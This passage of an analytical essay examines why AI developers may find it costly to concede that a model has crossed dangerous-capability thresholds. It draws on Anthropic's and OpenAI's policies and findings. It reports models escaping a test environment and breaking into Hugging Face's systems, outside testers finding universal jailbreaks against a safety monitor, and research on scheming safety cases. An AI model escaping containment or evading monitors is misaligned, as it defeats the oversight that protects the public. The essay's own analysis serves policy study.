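# Making it cheaper for AI developers to admit that a model has dangerous capabilities

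## What it means to concede a dangerous capability, and what it can cost

The companies that build the most advanced AI models test each new one for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many have published policies on what they will do if a model has such an ability. They may have to tighten security, restrict who can use the model, or hold it back. The company itself usually decides whether the model has the ability. Admitting that it does can therefore be expensive, while falsely denying it has no consequences for the company unless someone finds out. Proposals to reduce the burden of admitting it include legal protection for companies that disclose a risk, rules that bind every developer alike, and having an outside body make the decision.

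### Thresholds, frameworks and findings

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps a capable model from causing harm, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The threshold contains no number, so somebody has to judge how much help is significant.

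A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which use capability thresholds. If a model has a specified capability, the developer must have the corresponding safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, a model that reaches the "High" level in some field needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

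A *threshold finding* is the judgment that a particular model has, has not, or may have crossed a threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of practice, describes several ways to gather evidence for such a finding. Developers can compare the new model with an older one they already consider safe, or test whether the new model removes a specific obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. They can also have novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference. Experts then judge what the results imply about real danger.

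That last step leaves a lot of room for judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks and found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition. It also found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final say. Anthropic is more explicit than most. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

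A *concession* is a finding in which the developer accepts that its model has crossed a threshold, or that it can no longer rule this out. In the second case, called a *precautionary concession*, the developer applies the safeguards without claiming that the model has the capability. OpenAI did this in August 2026 for cyberattack abilities in its model Astra, and later concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold. A *false denial* is a finding, unsupported by the developer's evidence, that a model is below a threshold. It may result from deceit or wishful thinking.

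### Why a concession ends the easiest argument for safety

Developers sometimes write a *safety case*, a structured document that sets out their reasons for thinking a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The easiest kind rests on an *inability argument*, the claim that the model is safe because it cannot do the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lays out the argument's standard form. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways users or the model itself could cause the catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out any of those plans. Finally, the developer shows that the model fails the tasks even after being trained specifically to succeed at them.

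Three further claims have to hold. The extra training must be good enough to bring out the ability if it exists, the model must not acquire the ability while in use, and the red team must be roughly as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues think the last claim could be hard to justify, because users keep building new software around a model and no red team will find the best version of that software.

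The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability is attractive because it needs no safeguards. If the model cannot help build a weapon, it matters much less who steals it or tricks it into answering. A developer that concedes the capability can no longer make this argument. This is true even if the concession is precautionary, because the developer was supposed to show that the model lacks the capability and has now said that it can't show this.

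Once a developer concedes a dangerous capability, it has to make a harder argument that the model is safe. It can make what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, that safeguards prevent the harm, or a trustworthiness argument, that the model could do the harm but reliably won't. (They also include deference to credible AI advisers, for much more powerful systems.) For a control argument, the developer has to pay to build the safeguards and then for another round of red-teaming to test them.

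Developers will probably face the consequences of conceding a dangerous capability more often. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability and expected models to outgrow that argument eventually. By August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) judged that the argument would likely stop being viable for the most capable systems. The same paper examines Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind presented it as an inability case, but it assumed human oversight of the model, so arguably it was a control case. Evidently, even a formal document can easily confuse the claim that a model can't do something with the claim that its developer would stop it. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's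 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research.

### The four costs

The cost of conceding is whatever the developer loses by conceding rather than denying. Safeguards it would have built anyway don't count.

**Safeguards (S).** Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's latest rewrite, describes the work of making models robust against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). Engineers had to build classifiers into the production systems and keep them cheap and smooth to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decided who could have exemptions. Partner companies that serve the models had to run the same safeguards. Safeguards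 also add running costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the overhead of one new monitoring system at roughly 20% of computing.

**Delay and business lost to rivals (D).** After its precautionary concession on Astra, OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Next Web also reported that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The concession does not explain all of these delays, because OpenAI was also responding to a break-in by its own AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

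At higher thresholds the delay could be far longer. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or accepting restrictions with a similar effect. He also thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. D therefore depends heavily on what other developers do, and is much smaller for each developer if they all delay together than if one delays alone.

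**Legal exposure (L).** If harm follows, a plaintiff can use a written concession in court as dated evidence that the developer knew of the risk. A concession can also trigger duties, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. On paper, a developer that denies crossing a threshold has no duties at that threshold to violate.

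**Reputation (R).** Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its framework required once GPT-5.3-Codex had become its first model at "high" cyber risk. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Whoever was right, the critics could make this accusation only because OpenAI had conceded the "high" risk. R is the hardest of the four to estimate, and its sign isn't certain, because some customers will avoid a model with a danger label but others may take the label as evidence of how good the model is.

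### The comparison

Against these costs stands the expected price of a false denial: the chance of being found out, *q*, times the loss that follows, *F*. F includes fines, damages, departing customers and staff, and having to withdraw the model. A developer that looks only to its own interest concedes when

S + D + L + R < q × F

Here is a worked case. The figures are invented, and they estimate nothing about any real company.

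| Term | What it covers | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Building and running the safeguards | $40 million |
| D | Delay and business lost to rivals | $100 million |
| L | Legal exposure from having the risk on record | $30 million |
| R | Reputation | $10 million |
| q | Chance that a false denial comes to light | 0.2 |
| F | Loss if it does | $500 million |

Conceding costs 40 + 100 + 30 + 10 = $180 million. Denying costs 0.2 × 500 = $100 million on average. A purely self-interested developer therefore denies, because denying is $80 million cheaper on average. It would change its answer only if conceding became cheaper or denying became more expensive, by enough to close that gap.

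Each proposal changes a different part of the inequality. Detaching consequences from the finding removes any part of S and D that the developer has imposed on itself. Applying the same rules to all developers reduces D, because rivals have to wait too. Sharing safeguards lowers S, and legal protection lowers L. Better detection raises q, and penalties raise F. With an outside decision-maker, the developer weighing these costs and risks no longer makes the finding. Later sections reuse these numbers to estimate how much each proposal helps.

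F counts only what the developer would lose, so denial can be the profitable choice even when it is terrible for everybody else. If a false denial led to an attack that cost the public $10 billion, F in this example would still be 500.

### Where the model is too simple

The inequality describes a developer that cares only about its own finances and knows what its model can do. Real developers differ from this in several ways.

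Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because under the policy of the time, finding that a model had crossed the next thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, though he is hardly a neutral witness on that point. His admission of the pressure is more believable because it is awkward. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the same incentive against declaring a threshold crossed, but it relays Anthropic's own reasoning and so adds little independent evidence.

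A developer's staff may also object to a false denial. Anthropic commits to showing its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, taking anonymous reports of noncompliance, and leaving staff free to raise safety concerns in public. Any employee who has seen the evidence could expose a false denial, so part of this effect belongs in q. The rest is harder to quantify, because some people will refuse to sign a finding they don't believe, whatever the odds of discovery.

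A developer may also be honestly uncertain. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, and this zone can be wide. Anthropic applied stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial among other efforts, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer in the grey zone that says "below the threshold" may not be lying, and q is presumably small because an outsider who disputes the finding can't prove it wrong.

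Wishful judgment requires no intent to deceive. Suppose a test result lands close to the threshold. A team that dreads finding a dangerous capability looks for faults in the test and asks for another run, though it would have accepted a comfortably low result. Each step is defensible, but the finding is still biased towards no. The four costs can therefore distort a finding even at a company where nobody has thought about q × F. Threatening to punish liars probably does little to influence people who don't believe they are lying, and removing the costs they dread might do more.

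### Cheaper is not the same as weaker

A developer can also lower the left side of the inequality by protecting people less, so it matters how the cost comes down.

With a *cheaper concession*, the developer loses less by telling the truth and the model keeps the same protection. For example, shielding a developer from some lawsuits when it discloses a risk is meant to lower L without changing the safeguards. A *cheaper safeguard* delivers the same protection for less money, as when a classifier needs half as much computing. It lowers S and so makes conceding easier, but it would be worth having even if every developer were candid. A *weaker safeguard* delivers less protection. It also makes conceding easier, because a developer that requires almost no protection has to spend almost nothing on safeguards when it admits a capability.

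Actual policy changes can be hard to classify. In May 2025, the same month it applied its stronger protections, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. For weapons, its stated reason was that the danger lay in large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which theft by a few employees was less likely to bring about. Whether Anthropic trimmed a safeguard that was too broad or weakened a needed one just as it came into force depends on whether that reasoning is right. OpenAI's revision of its framework a month earlier is easier to classify. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That reduces what the company would lose by admitting that a model is at the critical level, but it does so by giving up some of the protection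 that the admission was supposed to trigger.

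## Whether the cost changes what developers report

Every proposal to make it cheaper for developers to admit dangerous capabilities assumes that their findings depend partly on what those findings cost them. If companies already report honestly regardless of cost, the proposals would save them money without making their findings more truthful. The evidence for the assumption is thin, consisting mainly of one insider's account and a short record of findings by two companies.

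### One insider's account

Karnofsky's February 2026 account is the most direct testimony. He felt pressure at Anthropic over two thresholds in the company's old policy. CBRN-4 was the next level of ability with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5 described a model that could dramatically speed up AI development, as Williams and Freund explain. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought that declaring either one crossed could do the company extreme damage and the public little good.

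He describes pressure on judgments about whether the models had the capabilities and whether the company's safeguards were on track to be strong enough. The second judgment is easy to overlook, but a developer that admits a capability and rates its own safeguards generously can still get most of the benefit of denying the capability.

Testimony like this is good evidence that the motive existed, but much weaker evidence of whether it changed any finding. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but a series of reasonable calls can still be biased. If careful experts could place a model anywhere from just below a threshold to just above it, a company could choose "just below" every time without ever being unreasonable. People under pressure are also bad at telling whether they gave way to it. And although the admission was awkward for Karnofsky's employer, it supported the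 new policy he had spent about a year arguing for, because the distortion of risk assessments was one of his main reasons for wanting it.

The pause he feared wasn't certain. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Staff apparently felt the pressure anyway, so the consequence people expect seems to matter more than what the policy strictly requires.

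Karnofsky remembers the lower threshold differently. At that level, the policy required Anthropic's models to resist jailbreaks, which was hard but possible. He credits the policy with getting researchers to prioritise the classifiers and busy departments to help install them. He saw no comparable way to meet the requirements at the higher thresholds. If he is right, a demanding requirement pushes a company towards denial only when staff can't see how to meet it without stopping work.

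### How a developer concedes without proof

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how a developer comes to concede, as a precaution, that a model may have a dangerous capability. OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, reached the "High" level for cyberattacks. The company studied past incidents that had caused severe harm and found that the attackers always needed three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice. OpenAI picked a test for each skill and set a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold.

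A model at the High level should pass all three tests, so a model that fails any of them is not at that level. Passing all three doesn't prove that a model is at the High level, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated network, for example, has no defenders who might notice the intruder. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out the High level. It applied the safeguards while stating that it had no definitive evidence of the capability.

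This procedure leaves less room for wishful thinking, since the company has to say in advance which results would prevent it from ruling out a dangerous capability. OpenAI also counts a refusal as a success when it judges thresholds, so that a model can't look weak because it declined to answer. But the developer still chooses the tests and the passing scores. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it lacked the required consistency. The two models did equally well on hacking puzzles, and they scored 87% and 90% on a benchmark of flaws in web applications. The change in the finding therefore depended on where OpenAI had set the passing scores and on the third test, the simulated network.

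OpenAI had at least warned in November 2025, when it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, that it expected models to reach High in the near future. Such a forecast makes it more awkward to deny later that a model has done so, and it gives engineers time to build the safeguards before anyone has to make that rating.

Precaution wastes effort if the danger turns out not to exist. Anthropic's concession in May 2025, which activated a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), was precautionary. The company spent a great deal of effort on a danger that it still couldn't show to be real nine months later, and Karnofsky is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the attention it got. A company that waits for proof avoids such waste, but it may not get that proof until an attack happens.

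### What followed each concession

The ASL-3 package included classifiers against jailbreaks and tighter security around the model's weights, in particular limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Karnofsky mentions no pause. Anthropic's revenue then grew steeply, reaching a reported rate of nearly $20 billion a year by the spring of 2026, according to Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The concession evidently didn't cripple the business. But better models and rising demand for AI would have lifted revenue anyway, so nobody knows how much revenue the safeguards cost Anthropic.

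In July 2025, OpenAI deployed its first system at the High level for biology, ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks. The company added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a slower model judged whether they were dangerous. OpenAI has since treated the GPT-5 family as High in biology too, so the rating now applies to its main products. It has published no estimate of lost sales.

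For GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI built a similar monitor for cyberattacks, tracked suspicious accounts, and required identity checks from people who often used the riskier functions. Other logged-in users had access by default. These safeguards still burdened some customers doing harmless work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about 24% of the answers the monitor flagged were high-risk.

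OpenAI published the finding on the day it launched the model, so admitting it caused no announced delay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, drew attention to the rating in a post on X that Fortune (2026) quoted, so he presumably didn't expect it to frighten many customers away. The safeguards were far from perfect. Outside testers attacking the monitor found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six dangerous requests in a test set, but OpenAI decided that these were no reason to hold back the launch. Part of the reason OpenAI could admit the finding without an announced delay is that the company itself decided how good the safeguards had to be.

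Astra was the first real test of a threshold that is expensive to reach. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced its precautionary concession about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), having reached that conclusion the night before. It then paused only the Astra work that did not meet new security controls. Even so, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of its own model's abilities.

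OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in training to the break-in at Hugging Face. The finding that Astra might be Critical led OpenAI to require the strictest security for all work on the model and to monitor the model whenever it used tools. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to the more secure systems. OpenAI does not say how much money either the break-in or the finding cost it. It would have had to improve its security after the break-in even if it had denied that Astra might be Critical.

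On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Experts working with the model had seen it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

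Less than four weeks passed between the first announcement and the first release, a short time for a threshold that was supposed to halt development. Outsiders can't tell from the dates alone whether OpenAI, which was already rebuilding its security after the break-in, met a demanding standard quickly or was lenient in judging its own safeguards sufficient.

The next Critical model was much easier to sell. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which operates desktop software, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to outside developers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra kept the protections built for Astra and cost half as much to use as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. Many things affect a model's price, but the Critical rating didn't prevent a cheap, mass-market release.

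In the worked example, the developer denies because conceding costs $180 million and a false denial costs only $100 million on average. A second concession might be much easier. If suitable safeguards already exist, S might fall from $40 million to $5 million and D from $100 million to $10 million. Conceding then costs 5 + 10 + 30 + 10 = $55 million, so the same developer tells the truth, even though it is no more honest than before. The temptation to deny should therefore be strongest for the first model to cross each threshold, and a long list of concessions at thresholds where safeguards already exist is weak evidence of how a company will behave at the next one.

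In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1, the threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. Conceding CB-1 probably added little cost, since the company had already been running ASL-3 protections for more than a year. If cost distorted either finding, it was more likely the one about CB-2.

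### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also admit a capability but dispute what the admission requires. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring a model at the High level for cyberattacks to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI had released the model without them. Senate Bill 53 had made the framework legally binding a month earlier, so the group argued that OpenAI had probably broken the law too.

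OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It argued from proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts that the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would have triggered the extra safeguards. The company was confident that it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher names two other commentators who agreed with Calvin. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

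Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI's position has a weakness, because the company treated uncertainty about cyberattacks as a reason to apply safeguards but a lack of evidence about long-range autonomy as a reason not to. It admits in the system card that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. If it had asked whether it could rule out such autonomy, it might well have concluded that it couldn't. The card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Although that wasn't a test of autonomy, it makes autonomy harder to rule out.

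OpenAI acknowledges in the card that its monitoring of internal use only reviewed activity afterwards, and that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. It was therefore ready to launch under its own reading but not under the Midas Project's. In the company's favour, it disclosed both the doubtful wording and the limits of its monitoring in the launch document, which suggests it was not determined to hide the problem.

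The dispute fits Karnofsky's description of pressure on judgments about safeguards. It also suggests that if developers can admit a capability more easily but the required safeguards remain expensive, some of their wishful thinking may move from the capability to the safeguards.

### The denials that nobody sees

All these cases are public because a company chose to announce a concession. A developer that falsely denies crossing a threshold publishes at most a sentence in a system card that the model is below it, and an honest denial looks the same. Counting concessions therefore can't show how often developers report truthfully. If ten models had crossed a threshold and their developers had conceded this for only four, the other six would look to the public like ordinary product launches.

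The lack of a proven false denial is also weak evidence that there have been none. If developers had made five false denials, and each independently had the worked example's invented 0.2 chance of being detected, the chance that all five would stay hidden is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the grey zone, the detection chance might be 0.05, which would raise that figure to about 77%.

The record also comes from only two companies, both of which publish a good deal about their findings. Other developers may respond differently to the same costs. Gallagher describes two ways of avoiding an awkward finding. One is to treat an improved model as the old one, so that the company never has to say whether the new one crosses a threshold. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini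 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material improvement. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first answered that the existing evaluations applied, and later that additional tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

In the second case, xAI had promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit didn't apply to coding models. The limit concerned honesty rather than a dangerous capability, but a developer could exempt a model from a capability threshold in the same way. Gallagher writes for a group that campaigns on these issues, so her choice of cases isn't neutral.

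On this evidence, the proposals' premise that cost changes what developers report is plausible but unproven. Developers concede that a model has dangerous capabilities when they already have safeguards or can build them quickly. The one insider who describes strong pressure to deny such capabilities felt it at thresholds where safeguards were neither in place nor quick to build. This pattern fits with cost influencing findings, but it also fits with developers being honest and their models not yet having crossed the thresholds whose safeguards cost more.

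### What would expose a false denial

An accident can reveal an ability that a developer has denied or played down. A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to doing so. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had rated High, and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes several specialists who thought this met the definition of Critical. OpenAI didn't answer when she asked about this. In its announcement about Astra two weeks later, the company still listed Sol as High.

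Even this incident didn't settle whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, because the threshold is hard to apply. One route to Critical requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, believed the models had reached the threshold but conceded that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough to count. Less conspicuous failures will be even easier to dispute. The chance of exposing a false denial therefore depends on how precisely the developer wrote its thresholds, as well as on how closely anyone is watching.

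Testers can also return to an old model with better methods. If they get it to do something that its developer had said it couldn't do, the original finding was wrong, but not necessarily dishonest, since the developer may not have had those methods. To show that the consequences of reporting the capability influenced the finding, an investigator would need internal records, such as earlier drafts, test runs that the company left out, or messages about how reporting it would affect the launch date. These could come from employees or a court case.

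Even without documents, a pattern across many findings would help show whether the consequences of admitting a dangerous capability influence results. If they do, scores should bunch just below the thresholds, and developers should change or repeat tests more often after a bad result than after a good one. Gallagher reports that a later xAI model scored 49% on the benchmark with the 50% limit. One such score could be luck, but twenty would be hard to explain that way. Developers release so few frontier models, and revise their tests so often, that this evidence will take years to accumulate.

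The best evidence might come from changing the consequences of reaching a threshold while keeping its definition the same. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. If fear of a pause had made the company reluctant to concede that a model had reached its higher thresholds, it should have become more willing to do so afterwards. It still placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 seven months later, which counts slightly against the idea that this fear alone kept its findings low. But Williams and Freund show that Anthropic also changed several thresholds in the same revision. It replaced two levels of AI research ability with one and divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel types. For a fair comparison, Anthropic would also have to judge its newer models by the old definitions and publish the results.

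## Removing the consequences a developer has attached to its own finding

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it kept publishing its judgments about whether its models had crossed dangerous-capability thresholds, but those judgments now obliged it to do less. *Detachment* means that a developer still reports its finding, but the finding no longer commits it to pause or to adopt a fixed set of safeguards. A developer can detach only the consequences it has imposed on itself, so its legal duties and the risk of lawsuits remain.

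A developer that detaches the consequences from a finding can leave the threshold and the safeguard as they were and withdraw only its promise to apply the safeguard when a model crosses the threshold. This differs from raising the threshold, which makes fewer models count as dangerous, and from weakening the safeguard, since the developer still has to apply the weaker version.

### What Anthropic's policy used to require

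Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, required the company to show that each new model was well below the thresholds. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed them, so conceding a crossing as a precaution carried the same obligations as being certain of it.

At the lower weapons threshold, those obligations were the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025. At the higher thresholds, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4, a standard that would protect a model's weights from theft by states. It never clearly defined the rest of ASL-4. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic was to pause development and deployment if a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready.

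Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, as the policy has done since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Most of the demanding measures are now only recommendations. SL4 in the table is a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, roughly enough to stop theft by states.

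| Ability | Required under version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan under version 3.4 | Recommended for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong case that small groups can't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make more advanced weapons | ASL-4 protections (expected) | ASL-3-strength protections over more uses, and advice to policymakers | Security near SL4, and resistance to jailbreaks by well-funded groups |
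| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Research on stronger security, central logs of AI development, alignment tests | Security near SL4, and controls that bind even the chief executive |

Anthropic promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It gave up obligations that had not yet taken effect, including a promise that, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, it would write a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

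### Goals and reports in place of obligations

Anthropic publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. It says these are not hard commitments, but it publicly grades its progress on them. In February 2026, it set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. A developer can evidently meet a goal without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic chose this one because it already had a promising technical approach, and it judged its own success.

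The company also publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. For each type of catastrophe, it estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It has to discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards meet its own recommendation for the industry, and why the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic can therefore report that a model has crossed a threshold, that the safeguards fall short of what it recommends, and that it is continuing anyway. Under the old policy, reporting this would have meant admitting that it was breaking its own commitment, unless it invoked an escape clause.

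### The argument for detachment

The case that Karnofsky and Anthropic make for the change has four steps:

1. Anthropic could not have met the higher requirements in time.
2. Pausing alone would have done the public little good.
3. Heavy self-imposed consequences distort a company's assessment of risk.
4. Lighter consequences therefore make honest reports easier.

In version 2.2, Anthropic had called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", so the claim that the requirements were out of reach is a reversal. Nine months later, when it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) quoted a RAND report's statement that the highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". This only partly supports the claim, because the old minimum for models that could dramatically speed up AI research was closer to SL4, although Anthropic had warned that it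 might need stronger security.

Karnofsky's better argument is that there was too little time, but a commitment to pause exists for exactly the case where the safeguards aren't ready. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also complains, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had not been proactive enough about ASL-4. Karnofsky, who saw the preparation from the inside, describes a choice between long shots that would probably waste effort and ordinary security improvements made in the hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

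The critics mostly don't defend the old requirements. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had assured him the company would pause if it couldn't withstand state-backed hackers. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should be held accountable for breaking a promise it had benefited from.

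The value of a lone pause is more disputed. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky adds that a company in the grey zone, unable to prove its models dangerous, would look alarmist and might help its rivals recruit and raise money. Williams and Freund answer that a pause would have credibly signalled danger and could have spurred other developers and governments to act together, though they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

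I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter Mowshowitz quotes, objects that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as fixed when its own leaders help to shape it. This seems right, though incomplete. If only collective action can make a pause worthwhile, a company that gives up its own pause has more reason to campaign for rules that would bind everyone. Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for regulators to have the power to block the training and release of models whose risks they judge unacceptable.

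Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he opposes promising one because he has little confidence that he could specify those circumstances in advance.

### Whether honesty follows

Even if Karnofsky is right that heavy consequences put pressure on Anthropic's assessments, removing the consequences would leave some of that pressure in place, because a company with no duty to pause would still rather tell customers, investors and legislators that its risks are low.

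A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI progress is steady overall, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. That may be a good reason, but a developer that can change a threshold when a model approaches it has less need to deny that the model has crossed it.

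Karnofsky says he would not have been excited to work on Risk Reports under the old policy, because Anthropic would constantly have had to argue either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were good enough. Removing that need should make it easier to write the reports honestly, but it may also make them easier to ignore. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz fears that without the prospect of having to stop, Anthropic will invest too little in precautions. Karnofsky replies that the old policy got most of its force from staff knowing that leaders had publicly backed a goal. He adds that embarrassment and poor performance reviews still give people a reason to meet such goals, but concedes that it is an open question whether this will be enough.

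A developer that removes these consequences also loses some trust. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, accepts that in 2023 and 2024 many colleagues made the commitments sound far more binding than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. Mowshowitz concludes that outsiders should treat the company's new promises as statements of intent. Readers have reason to be wary of the company's reassurances, which make up most of a report that finds the risk low, but less reason to discount its admissions, since a company gains little by inventing faults.

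### The worked example without the pause

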